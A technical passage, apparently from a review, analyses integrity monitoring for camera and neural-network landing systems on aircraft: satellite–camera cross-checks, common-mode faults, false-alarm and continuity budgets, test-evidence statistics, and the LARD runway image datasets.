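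Thys and colleagues keep satellite and camera data separate by running two filters. Both use inertial and barometric data, but one adds corrected satellite positions and the other adds camera measurements. The aircraft follows the satellite filter until the system declares satellite service unavailable, then switches to the camera filter, and the crew sees no difference in the guidance.

With a single filter, satellite and camera faults would have to share one integrity budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. If that were split equally between noise, satellite faults and camera faults, satellite faults would get about 0.7 × 10⁻⁷. The two-filter design gives them 10⁻⁷, so adding the camera does not make the satellite integrity requirement stricter. It also loosens the continuity requirement, because satellite guidance is allowed to fail 12.5 times as often when a camera can take over.

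This design has been analyzed but has no flight results. Its switch responds to a loss of satellite service, so a counterfeit signal that appears healthy could keep the aircraft on a false position. Comparing the two filters while both are working could expose such a signal and would also test the camera before the aircraft needs it. However, an error in the inertial unit or barometric altimeter could affect both filters in the same way.

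### What has flown

The landing system in the German C2Land project navigates mainly by satellite and uses visible-light and infrared cameras to monitor the satellite position, especially below 200 feet (TU Braunschweig, *Safe landings without navigation aids on the ground*, 2019). *Optical Aircraft Positioning for Monitoring of the Integrated Navigation System* (Hecker, Angermann and colleagues, 2019) traces such optical checks back to the 1960s.

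The Braunschweig team first recorded manually flown approaches in its Dornier Do 128-6 to develop the image processing. In late May 2019, the system automatically landed a modified Diamond DA42 at Wiener Neustadt in Austria. The test pilot reported that it touched down precisely on the centreline, but neither TU Braunschweig's account nor *"Eyes" for the autopilot*, from its Munich partner TUM, gives position errors, protection levels or a missed-detection rate. The landing showed that the combination could steer an aircraft, but it provides little evidence of how often the monitor would miss a fault.

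The European-Japanese VISION project went further with integrity calculations but tested them less realistically. *Validation of Integrated Safety-enhanced Intelligent flight cONtrol*, a project report on the European Union's research portal, CORDIS, describes two camera systems flown on an uncrewed K50 aircraft, one with a single camera and one with a stereo pair. Both processed runway images in real time.

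The project's navigation filters combined camera output with satellite, ILS and inertial data, detected faults and calculated protection levels. The researchers tested these filters in simulation, using artificial sensor data when the filter controlled the simulated aircraft and real sensor data when it did not. CORDIS calls the integrity work a feasibility study and gives no error or missed-detection figures.

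A later paper with a narrower aim, *Optical Navigation Sensor for Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft during Final Approach*, reports flight tests of a pair of single cameras and results from running the image processing on C2Land's flight data. It deliberately measures the camera's performance without help from other sensors. A designer needs to know that unaided performance before setting the thresholds for a comparison.

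None of this work solves the problem for a learned component. Zhu and colleagues found no tools that could guarantee the integrity of a position from a neural network, and their proposed framework excludes networks that estimate the pose directly from an image. Four years later, Bruvik and colleagues wrote that most camera integrity methods were still built around sensor fusion or maps rather than keypoints marked by a network.

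### If satellites can check the camera, why carry a camera?

If satellite positioning is good enough to expose a camera error, the aircraft could use it for guidance instead of the camera. Jamming the satellite signal would also remove the check just when the aircraft depends on the camera.

Results from road vehicles give some support to the first half of this objection. *GNSS Imaging Data Fusion for Integrity Enhancement in Autonomous Vehicles* combined a camera and a digital map with satellite positioning and monitored the result with solution separation. The camera helped less when the satellite guidance was better. The protection level along the road fell by about 70% with one satellite constellation, such as GPS, but by only about 15% with two.

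A satellite position can be accurate enough to follow but not trustworthy enough to land on. According to TUM, pilots have to take over from GPS guidance at 60 m or higher because a receiver cannot always detect disturbances in its signals. A camera can help even if it is no more trustworthy than the satellites. If each source is dangerously wrong in 1 of 10,000 approaches and their faults are independent, both are wrong in 1 of 100 million. Even then, comparing the two would miss the error only if both were wrong in nearly the same way.

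Jamming doesn't end the check immediately either, because the inertial unit can *coast*, or continue from its last corrected position. Suppose that when the satellites disappear, the standard deviations are 3 m for sideways position and 0.1 m/s for sideways speed, with a constant acceleration error of about 0.001 m/s². A tilt error of just 0.006 degrees would cause that much. After t seconds, the position's standard deviation is

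σ(t) = √(3² + (0.1t)² + (0.0005t²)²).

The table shows solution separation applied to this inertial position and a camera position with a standard deviation of 2 m. The false-alarm and missed-detection rates are the same as before.

| Time since satellites were lost | Standard deviation of inertial position | Alert threshold | Protection level for a camera fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3.2 m | 12 m | 24 m |
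| 40 s | 5.1 m | 21 m | 40 m |
| 60 s | 6.9 m | 29 m | 55 m |
| 150 s | 19 m | 83 m | 154 m |

The check meets the 40 m limit for about 40 seconds. An airliner flies 2.8 km in that time, which could be most of the distance over which a camera is accurate. CORDIS's *Improving image processing for airplane landing systems* describes a system, tested in simulators and on recorded video, that detected the runway from almost 6 km in clear weather but gave accurate positions only in the last 3 km. With a cheaper inertial unit whose acceleration error is 0.02 m/s², the check would meet the limit for only about 19 seconds.

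Large errors remain detectable for longer. After 150 seconds, the detection threshold of 83 m is too large for precise guidance but still far below the 200 m between the parallel runways. However, the inertial unit must have started with a good position. A typical navigation-grade unit left uncorrected drifts by about 1 nautical mile an hour, or 200 m in six or seven minutes. If the cargo aircraft in the earlier example flew through jamming long before its approach, it would need another way to identify the runway, such as a radio beacon or the number painted on the runway.

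A coarse position can also prevent the software from choosing the wrong runway. Thys and colleagues suggest using one to limit where in the image the software looks. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a parallel runway 200 m to the side appears about 133 pixels from the correct one at a distance of 3 km. An error of 10 m in the aircraft's position shifts the expected location by 7 pixels, and a heading error of 0.1 degrees shifts it by less than 4. A search window extending 50 pixels to either side of the expected location would therefore normally exclude the wrong runway.

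Additional cameras don't depend on satellites. A stereo pair measures distance from the shift between its two images, so it needs no runway width from a database. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 2 m apart, the shift is 4 pixels at 1 km, and an error of a tenth of a pixel changes the measured distance by about 25 m. At 3 km, the same error changes it by about 225 m, so this check is useful mainly near the runway.

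An infrared camera can detect a runway in the dark if the surface is warmer or cooler than the ground around it. The Braunschweig researchers' infrared camera could detect the runway surface from about 2 km, but the painted markings were visible only in colour images, from less than 600 m. Comparing infrared and colour images can therefore check the runway's outline, but may not confirm the location of a marking.

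### What separate sensors have in common

The figure of 1 in 100 million for two simultaneous faults holds only if the faults are independent. If 1% of camera faults come with a matching fault in the other source, the rate is 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. A designer therefore has to trace what each source relies on.

An error in the runway database can affect several sources at once, although comparing them can expose some of these errors. Suppose the listed coordinates are 15 m too far to one side. Satellite guidance will then lead the aircraft 15 m off the centreline, even if the signals are perfect. *A versatile real-time vision-led runway localisation system for enhanced autonomy* raises the same risk for inaccurate digital maps. The camera detects the real runway, so it will disagree with the satellite guidance. But Zhu and colleagues review a method that treats landmarks as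 extra satellites and first uses GPS to remove constant errors from the camera's measurements. This correction could hide the 15 m difference.

If two cameras each estimate distance using the same wrong runway width, their estimates will be wrong by the same proportion. If someone enters the wrong runway into the flight plan, the positions from satellite navigation and the camera will match even though the aircraft is approaching the wrong runway.

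The search window also makes the camera check depend on the satellite position. If a spoofer shifts that position sideways by the distance between two runways, the window may cover the wrong one. The network then marks a real runway in the expected place, and the camera appears to confirm the false satellite position. To avoid this, the software could occasionally search the whole image and check how many runways it finds.

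A single fault in the inertial unit can also corrupt both sides of a comparison if the unit supplies the camera's orientation as well as the position used to check the camera.

Timing errors act like position errors. At 70 m/s, using an image 0.3 seconds late puts the estimated position 21 m behind the true one. If the aircraft is turning at 3 degrees per second, pairing that image with the current heading also causes a sideways error of about 31 m at a range of 2 km. *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach*, from the VISION project, presents a filter that handles the delay. The system triggers the camera itself, so the filter has the time of each image and can apply the correction to that moment once processing finishes.

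Zhu and colleagues want protection levels to include any remaining timing error between sensors. Comparing the sensors will not reveal a clock fault that delays all of them equally. A half-second delay would make them all place the aircraft 35 m behind its true position.

Weather is the most obvious reason a visible-light camera and a thermal camera might fail together. Thick fog scatters infrared as well as visible light, so it can blind both. Patchy fog that hides only the far end of the runway is more dangerous, because it could mislead both networks in the same way. Bright sun is less likely to affect both, because glare that overwhelms a visible-light camera may leave a thermal image usable.

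Two cameras can't check each other if the software merges their images before calculating a position, because this leaves only one position. GPS World describes a C2Land method that fuses image data this way. On recordings from two flight campaigns, it detected the runway throughout the final approach. A designer who wants both the benefits of fusion and a cross-check between cameras would also have to process each camera's images separately.

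Radar depends much less on visibility and would keep working in fog that blinds both visible-light and infrared cameras, although it could still share their database, clock and inertial unit. Veneruso's design for aircraft that land at vertiports uses radar alongside a camera whose neural network finds the landing pattern. An integrity monitor checks the camera's measurements before they enter the Kalman filter.

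## How many false alarms can a landing system tolerate?

A camera that is the aircraft's only guidance can tolerate almost no false alarms, while a backup camera can tolerate them on a few approaches in 100. ICAO's continuity figure for satellite guidance allows 8 losses per million 15-second periods. If a camera held to that limit takes ten images a second and every rejected image triggers an alert, the monitor may reject only about 1 good image in 19 million. Alerting only after several rejections in a row would allow a much higher rejection rate if the rejections were independent, but most of this gain disappears when the same glare spoils consecutive images.

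### What happens after an alert

The mildest outcome of a false alarm is a switch to another landing aid. Bruvik and colleagues assume that other instruments can take over whenever the protection level is too large. If no other aid is available, a pilot who can see the runway can take over and land by eye. Otherwise the aircraft has to go around.

Pilots train for go-arounds but seldom fly them. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, found one in every 340 approaches in data from almost 500,000 airline flights. On average, a short-haul pilot flies one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years. About 1 in 10 go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. (The true share could be lower if crews are more likely to report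 eventful go-arounds.)

Of the go-arounds in the flight data, 40% began below 500 feet, 15% below 200 feet and 7% below 50 feet, where an airliner is about four seconds from the runway. The project also reviewed 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports to find out what makes some of them dangerous. In the 18 riskiest, the crew delayed the decision in 39% and faced a complex situation in 50%, compared with 8% for each in go-arounds of moderate risk. The riskiest were also more likely to surprise the crew and to begin below the decision altitude. The sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of an accident, but a go-around prompted by a false alarm at 150 feet would have several of these features.

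Continuing to land can be more dangerous than going around. An earlier Flight Safety Foundation study, which Blajev and Curtis cite, concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. An alert is therefore worth the risk of a go-around when the approach is dangerous, but a false alarm adds that risk to an approach that would have ended safely.

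### How false alarms affect crews

The FAA (2022, section 25.1322) requires designers of crew alerts for large aeroplanes to minimise the effects of "false and nuisance alerts". A false alert comes from a fault in the alerting system, while a nuisance alert is an unnecessary alert from a system that is working as designed. A monitor that rejects a good position because the image is unusually bright would usually cause a nuisance alert, although both kinds count as false alarms in an integrity budget.

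The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) explains how to comply. Frequent false alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the system, so they may ignore a real alert. The crew must be able to silence a faulty alert that interferes with flying, but not with a control they could operate out of habit. Designers should inhibit an alert if responding to it or being distracted by it could cause a hazard. This could justify suppressing a camera alert just before touchdown if the pilot is landing by eye. But in an automatic landing, suppressing an alert about a real fault would amount to a missed detection.

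The guidance sets no numerical limit on false alerts, but experience with terrain warnings suggests that too many could deter pilots from responding quickly. A terrain awareness and warning system warns the crew to pull up if the aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports a UK Civil Aviation Authority study that found seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one in 2005–06.

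The International Air Transport Association (IATA) tells crews to follow terrain warnings without hesitation and, at night or in cloud, not to delay their response while they diagnose the cause. Earlier research found that pilots often do delay. FlightGlobal suggests that nuisance warnings may erode pilots' confidence in the warnings, so that some look for the cause when they should be climbing.

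Terrain warnings have become more reliable since then, but crews still sometimes respond slowly or not at all. According to the NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, crew response is now the main limitation of these systems. The association is surveying pilots to find out why the response rate is low. Nuisance warnings are a plausible cause. The NBAA says pilots have reported terrain alerts on ordinary visual approaches to an airport near Las Vegas, but the evidence does not show how much of the problem is due to nuisance warnings.

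Crews also disregard limits they consider unrealistic. Airlines tell pilots to go around if an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, but Blajev and Curtis found that pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. They recommend removing criteria that catch very low-risk approaches, partly because going around could be riskier than continuing. They also argue that automatic alerts could be the most effective way to improve these decisions. This suggests that alerts from a landing monitor would help crews as long as crews seldom have reason to doubt them.

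### From a continuity requirement to a rate per image

At ten images a second, a camera takes 150 images in 15 seconds. If every rejection triggers an alert and the rejections are independent, the rate allowed per image is

8 × 10⁻⁶ / 150 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸.

The limit is one false alarm in about 520 hours of continuous operation. In their simulation, Bruvik and colleagues allow a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ per image. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm over 15 seconds would be about 1.5 × 10⁻³, or about 190 times the limit. Over 100,000 approaches, the last 15 seconds alone would produce about 150 false alarms. Airlines now fly about 290 go-arounds in that many approaches.

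The same false-alarm limit would also work for a backup camera. The scheme by Thys and colleagues allows false alarms to make a backup unusable on about 3 of 100 approaches. A 150-second approach contains 1,500 images, so the monitor may reject at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the good ones, which is twice the rate in the simulation.

If the camera is the only guidance, correct alerts count against continuity just as false alarms do, because the aircraft loses its guidance either way. If a network had a dangerous fault in 1 of 1,000 approaches, a monitor that caught every fault and never raised a false alarm would still interrupt guidance at about 12 times the allowed rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. Adjusting the monitor can't fix that, so the network has to produce fewer dangerous faults.

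But a better network makes each alert less credible. If its dangerous faults fall to 1 in 100,000 approaches and the monitor's false alarms use up the rest of the allowance, there would be seven false alarms for each genuine alert, the same ratio as in the British study of terrain warnings. A designer who wants crews to trust the alerts may therefore need a lower false-alarm rate than continuity requires.

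### Trading false alarms for missed detections

The residual test checks whether the runway corners fit a possible view, and its rates of false alarms and missed faults both depend on one threshold. The table covers the case with four corners and an unknown orientation, where the test has two spare measurements. The last column assumes a corner fault that produces a residual of about 7 standard deviations.

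| Good images rejected | Threshold, standard deviations | Chance of a false alarm in 15 s | Chance of missing the fault in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2.6 | Over 99% | Less than 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 14% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 | 0.15% | 1 in 80 |
| 1 in 19 million | 5.8 | 0.0008% | About 1 in 10 |

Only the last row meets the continuity requirement with single-image alerts, but its miss rate for this fault is about eight times the 1 in 80 allowed in the simulation. The designer can restore the allowed rate by accounting for larger undetected faults, up to about 8 standard deviations instead of 7, which increases the fault term of the protection level by about 14%. The aircraft is then as safe as before, but the system is available less often because the protection level exceeds the alert limit more often.

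A 14% increase is worth accepting to cut false alarms by a factor of 190, but an overconfident network would cancel nearly all of the improvement. If the true spread of the corner errors is 1.2 times the network's estimate, the false-alarm rate in the last row rises to about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per image.

### Waiting for several rejections

Designers can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold by withdrawing the guidance only after several rejections in a row. With five, a false alarm can begin at any of the first 146 images in a 15-second period. If the monitor rejects each good image independently with probability p, the requirement is roughly

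146 × p⁵ ≤ 8 × 10⁻⁶,

which gives p ≈ 3.5%. The next table shows other choices.

| Rejections in a row | Good images the monitor may reject | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005% | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.3 s |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 19% | 1 s |

Five rejections take half a second, during which an airliner flies 35 m. This delay uses a twelfth of the six-second time to alert for Category I satellite guidance, but a quarter of the two seconds for a Category III ILS. The software also needs part of the time to alert to process the images and issue the warning.

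Requiring an unbroken run makes real faults harder to catch, because a single accepted image resets the count. If the monitor rejects each dangerous image with a probability of 50%, about 38% of lasting faults produce no run of five rejections within six seconds. A rule that requires any five rejections among the last ten images would miss fewer than 0.3% of them, but the monitor could then reject only about 1.4% of good images instead of 3.5%. Both calculations again assume that the images are independent.

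### Why successive images spoil the calculation

Glare, haze and an odd runway surface last longer than the tenth of a second between images. Suppose that after the monitor rejects a good image, it has a 90% chance of rejecting the next one. An episode of false rejections then lasts a second on average, and about two-thirds of episodes reach five rejections in a row. If the monitor still rejects 3.5% of good images overall, the chance of a false alarm in 15 seconds is about 30%, nearly 40,000 times the requirement.

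With persistent glare, a monitor that waits for five rejections before alerting could reject only about 8 × 10⁻⁷ of good images and still meet the requirement. If it alerted after a single rejection, it could reject about 5 × 10⁻⁷, because clustered rejections cause fewer separate alarms. Waiting for five rejections therefore raises the tolerable rate by a factor of only 1.6, compared with more than 600,000 when images are assumed to be independent.

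Waiting longer before alerting helps only if the disturbance ends during the wait. Waiting five seconds would raise the tolerable rate to about 1 in 8,000 but leave only one second of the Category I time to alert. If low sun affects the whole approach, waiting does not help. The system could tolerate conditions that unexpectedly cause such a lasting false alarm on at most 1 in 125,000 approaches.

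Assuming that false rejections are independent can make a poor monitor look adequate. The three combined monitors that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images rejected 39% of the good outputs. If those rejections were independent, a system that waited for 18 in a row before raising an alarm would meet the continuity requirement with a delay of 1.8 seconds. But many of them came from the aircraft's position or the brightness of the scene, which change little in that time. The single-image results don't show how long false rejections would last on a real approach, so a developer has to measure this on complete image sequences.

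### Rejecting an image, withdrawing guidance or refusing an approach

A monitor can act in three ways, and each has its own tolerable rate.

| Action | Main cost | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one image | A slightly less certain position | Several in 100 images, if they are scattered |
| Withdraw the guidance | Continuity, and possibly a go-around | 8 in a million 15-second periods if the camera is the only guidance |
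| Refuse to start the approach | Availability, through a delay or diversion | Several in 100 approaches if the camera is a backup |

Rejecting a single image does little harm because the Kalman filter can continue with the inertial sensors until the next image arrives. If the monitor rejects one image in ten at random, the camera's contribution to the position uncertainty grows by only about 5%. But rejecting images one by one is unsafe during a lasting fault. If the camera produces ten images a second that show the wrong runway and the monitor catches nine of them, one still reaches the filter every second and pulls the position towards that runway. After repeated rejections, the system should therefore also treat the images it accepts as less reliable.

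Even when the system withdraws the camera's guidance, it need not always alert the crew. The FAA notes that the failure of one sensor among several may not require the pilot's attention, while the failure of the only sensor should produce an alert. An aircraft with a working ILS receiver could therefore stop using the camera without alerting the crew. But if satellite jamming has left the cargo aircraft from the earlier example with only its camera, the crew has to know at once that the camera's guidance has been withdrawn.

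A check before the approach lets the system refuse some approaches in advance instead of withdrawing guidance during them. Suppose low sun would cause a false alarm in the last 15 seconds of 1 in 100 approaches, which is 1,250 times the continuity allowance. If the system refuses those approaches, the aircraft can wait, use another runway or divert. Availability falls by one percentage point, but the refused approaches no longer count against continuity.

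However, the check can miss no more than about 8 in every 10,000 approaches that would fail. Meeting that limit is conceivable for low sun, because software can calculate the sun's direction for any runway and time, but it is much harder for patchy fog. A cautious check will also refuse some approaches that would have succeeded. If it refuses three of these for each one that would have failed, availability falls by four percentage points.

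A second check can use the camera itself. The 15 seconds that count towards continuity end at the decision altitude, so they begin when an airliner on a 3-degree path is about 380 feet (116 m) above the runway. If the camera finds the runway from 6 km away, the monitor has nearly a minute to examine images before the 15 seconds begin. In that time, it can apply a strict limit and abandon the approach if too many images fail.

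Abandoning the approach at that height counts against availability, but it still means a go-around if the aircraft has no other aid. The crew does have more height, though, and can prepare for the possibility. In the review by Blajev and Curtis, crews were more likely to have expected the go-arounds that carried no particular risk. Below 380 feet, the monitor can use a looser limit to avoid late false alarms. That limit must still meet the integrity requirement, because a new fault can occur after the earlier, stricter check.

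### Landing with no pilot aboard

The FAA's alerting guidance is for aircraft with a crew. Nuisance alerts can make pilots hesitate, but they don't change how the software responds on an aircraft without a crew. However, such an aircraft has no pilot to land it by eye, so a false alarm leads to a go-around unless the aircraft has another landing aid.

Thys and colleagues' risk budget allows guidance to fail on 1 in 10,000 approaches only because it assumes that the crew copes with all but 1 in 2,000 of these losses. Without a crew or a substitute for one, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ losses per approach, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per image if a single image can trigger an alert. If an automatic go-around succeeds in all but 1 in 1,000 cases, the limit rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ losses per approach. The tolerable false-alarm rate therefore depends mainly on how reliably the aircraft can get to safety without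 the camera.

A successful go-around does not solve the problem if the cause of the alarm is still there on the next attempt. Suppose false alarms end 1 in 1,000 approaches and the aircraft has fuel for three attempts. If the alarms are independent, all three attempts fail on one flight in a billion. If haze caused the first alarm and gives each later attempt a 50% chance of failing, all three fail on one flight in 4,000. The aircraft therefore needs a different landing aid, or enough fuel to reach an airport with different weather.

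In the last few seconds before touchdown, continuing may be safer than going around. From 50 feet, an airliner touches down in about four seconds, and a good inertial unit that starts with an accurate position drifts sideways by less than a metre in that time. The autopilot could finish the landing on inertial data alone. But if the alert is genuine, the bad images may have corrupted the position before the monitor detected them. The software would need to keep a position from before the fault began that is accurate enough to meet the touchdown limits.

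## How much test evidence does a monitor need?

A developer can measure a false-alarm rate of a few per cent within a few hundred approaches. Missed detections take far longer to measure because they must be much rarer. Showing directly that a dangerous error goes undetected on at most 1 in 10 million approaches requires about 30 million approaches with no undetected dangerous error. Testing the monitor on a collection of faults takes far fewer trials, but the results are useful only if those faults resemble the ones that will occur in service. The public runway images are too few and too similar to establish that resemblance, so a developer also needs simulation, deliberately introduced faults and trials on real flights.

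### What a clean record proves

If a system fails on a fraction p of approaches, the chance of N independent approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. After a clean record, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains is

p ≈ 3 / N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Even one failure makes the required number of approaches much larger:

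| Undetected dangerous errors in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Approaches needed to show 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / N | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / N | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / N | 63 million |

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a cargo airline whose 35 small aircraft make more than 400 flights a week. At one approach per flight, the airline would take about 1,400 years to fly 30 million approaches. It could fly enough approaches to support a rate of 10⁻⁴, the paper's target for its runway detector, in about 17 months.

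### Testing faults and misses separately

An integrity budget multiplies the rate of dangerous faults by the share that the monitor misses, so a developer can test the two separately. In the simulation by Bruvik and colleagues, the monitor is allowed to miss 1 in 80 faults. To support that figure, the developer needs to test about 240 independent faults if the monitor catches them all, or about 380 if it misses one. A stricter limit of 1 miss in 10,000 takes 30,000 faults.

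This split doesn't reduce the number of approaches needed if the developer waits for faults to happen. If 1 approach in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, collecting 240 faults takes 240,000 approaches. The combined risk would then be at most 10⁻³ × 0.0125, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, the same bound those approaches would give without the split. The split helps only if the developer can produce faults with less effort than flying takes, and artificial faults may differ from real ones.

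Multiplying two limits also reduces the confidence in the result. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. Keeping 95% confidence in the product requires testing each part to 97.5%, which raises the number of faults required from 240 to about 295.

A second monitor can reduce the number of test faults needed. Suppose the residual test and a comparison with the inertial position each miss 1 fault in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1 fault in 10,000, and testing each monitor on 300 faults would be enough. To avoid assuming independence, the developer can collect 300 faults that the residual test missed and check that the comparison catches every one.

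### When the same conditions cause the fault and the miss

Multiplying the average rates is valid only if the monitor works equally well wherever faults occur. In the example below, low sun makes the network fail more often and makes its failures harder to detect.

| Light | Share of approaches | Approaches with a dangerous fault | Faults the monitor misses | Undetected errors per million approaches |
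|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Low sun | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 40 |

Suppose the developer takes 2% of the test faults from low sun, to match its share of approaches. The monitor then misses about 0.3% of the test faults. Multiplying this by the average fault rate gives 2.7 undetected errors per million approaches, but the true figure is about 40. The estimate is too low because low sun accounts for 2% of the approaches but 45% of the faults. The developer should either take 45% of the test faults from low sun or calculate the risk separately for each kind of light and add the results.

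### Images are not trials

Thousands of images from one approach count for little more than one trial, because they share the same runway, weather and light. Suppose a test set has n images in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same group. The set then carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. If ρ is 0, every image counts. If ρ is 1, the images in a group all pass or fail together, and each group counts once.

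The published sets differ greatly in how many images they have per runway or flight. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) has about 450 training images per runway but only 28 test images per runway. *LARD 2.0* has about 110,000 images of close to 980 runways, half of them for testing. Durand and colleagues tested on 3,488 real images from nine flights. The table shows how much test evidence these sets would provide for three values of ρ. A developer would have to measure ρ.

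| Image set | Images | Groups | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD, training | 14,433 | 32 runways | 310 | 64 | 32 |
| LARD, synthetic test | 2,212 | 79 runways | 600 | 150 | 79 |
| LARD 2.0, test half | About 55,000 | About 490 runways | 4,500 | 970 | 490 |
| Durand and colleagues, real test | 3,488 | 9 flights | 88 | 18 | 9 |

At a correlation of 0.1, LARD's test set provides about twice as much evidence as its training set, although it has less than a sixth as many images. Nine independent flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate per flight is below 28%.

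Even the number of runways can exaggerate the variety. LARD's 32 training runways are at 16 airports, and the first version of the dataset included only airports with a single runway. So the 32 are presumably 16 strips of pavement, each seen from both ends.

### What to count as a separate trial

The right unit for splitting the images depends on what the developer wants to claim. To claim that a system works at airports it wasn't trained on, the developer has to keep whole airports out of the training set, as *LARD 2.0* does. Dario and colleagues split their images by runway because images of the same runway are too similar. A split by runway is better than a split by image, but it can still put one end of a runway in the training set and the other in the validation set.

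Durand and colleagues make a narrower claim. They deliberately train on every runway at the 65 airports that their airline serves, plus alternates, and call this "healthy" overfitting. They split the data by landing, so the test set can include runways from the training set but not the same approaches. This is reasonable for an aircraft that flies only to listed airports, but the developer needs approaches from many different days because snow or repainting can change how a runway looks.

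Tests also need to cover different seasons and light. A hundred approaches recorded over one snowy weekend show only how the system handles that snowfall. Four seasons and three kinds of light make 12 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each takes 300 independent approaches per combination, or 3,600 in total, and doing this separately for 65 airports takes 234,000. ICAO's integrity figure applies to any approach, so it isn't enough to show a low average failure rate across all conditions, which would take only 300 approaches.

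Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence it provides. A monitor that misses 1 fault in 80 on average has a 5% chance of catching all 240 faults in the test set. If a developer tries 20 such monitors on the same set, the chance that at least one passes by luck can reach 64%. Durand and colleagues therefore want a separate certification team to hold the test images and tell the developers only the general features of any failures.

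### What the LARD images represent

LARD's synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite pictures. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 of the training images against the approach cone in the stated ODD and found only 7,868 (64%) inside it. They could not check weather or lighting because the dataset doesn't record them.

How the generator chooses positions may explain the result. It adds bell-curve noise to the middle of the range for each of six values, including distance, path angle and roll. If each value stays within its range on 93% of images, independently of the others, all six do so on only about 65%. If a test set included images from outside the cone, its failure rate would cover different conditions from those in the safety case.

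*LARD 2.0* makes the geometry more realistic. It allows up to 30 degrees of roll beyond 4,500 m but only 10 degrees within 2,500 m. It also adds airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial traffic. It still covers only clear weather. It also draws positions evenly across each range, so about 35% of its nominal path angles are steeper than 4 degrees. If real path angles were normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, only 2.3% would be that steep. A developer would have to reweight the results to get a failure rate for real operations.

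The researchers began with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because of poor imagery. They later discarded images in which the runway markings were badly degraded or missing. This removes rendering errors, but it could also remove real runways with worn paint, which a network might find difficult.

The expanded dataset provides some evidence about confusion between runways. A detector trained to find only runways whose approach cone contained the aircraft also found 57% of the runways just outside those limits in the test images. Training a detector only on the right runways doesn't teach it to ignore their neighbours, so a monitor needs tests with several runways in view.

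### How much accuracy is lost on real images

None of these studies reports how much performance drops from synthetic to real images. Ducoffe and colleagues define a test for this, in which a network trains on synthetic images of five runways and is then tested on finding the same runways in real footage, but they report no result. *LARD 2.0* tests only on synthetic images.

LARD's 103 real images could not provide strong evidence for a landing monitor. They cover 38 runways, and a perfect score on 38 independent runways would show only that the failure rate is below about 8%. Most of the images come from cockpit videos on the internet, which don't include the aircraft's position. A tester can therefore check whether the network found the runway's corners, but not whether the position estimated from them was dangerously wrong.

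The nearest substitute is the drop in performance when a detector trained on images from one generator is tested on images from another. *LARD 2.0* uses five generators, trains a detector on each, and tests every detector on all five. The detector trained only on the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the rest. Training on all five gave the best average result. Renderings of the same runway can therefore differ enough to mislead a network, and real images may differ from all five. The generators also share aircraft positions, so five renderings of one position are not five independent trials.

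### Deriving the operating conditions from data

A list of ranges is a crude description of where an aircraft flies, because it allows combinations that never occur. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead build the ODD from recorded conditions. Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded point and combines the bumps:

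α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)).

Each αᵢ is close to 1 near its recorded point and falls towards 0 further away. A new condition x is inside the ODD if α(x) exceeds a threshold. The developer uses separate recordings to set the threshold so that it excludes only a chosen share of valid conditions. Before defining the αᵢ, the method merges records that differ by less than the recording resolution, so repeating the same condition doesn't enlarge the ODD.

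The method was tested on aircraft collision avoidance data for which the correct limits of the operational design domain (ODD) were already known. More than 99% of the test points it accepted were valid. But at a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions, it accepted only 59% of the valid points in one dataset and 46% in the other, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD.

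For a runway camera, such a map could expose gaps in the test data, like a lack of approaches with both low sun and a strong crosswind. But it cannot show where the system is safe. The researchers warn that it shows where data are dense, so a dangerous condition that appears often in the recordings would count as part of the ODD.

### Simulation that looks for failures

Simulation can produce rare conditions on demand. *Importance sampling* runs the dangerous ones more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference:

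P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ).

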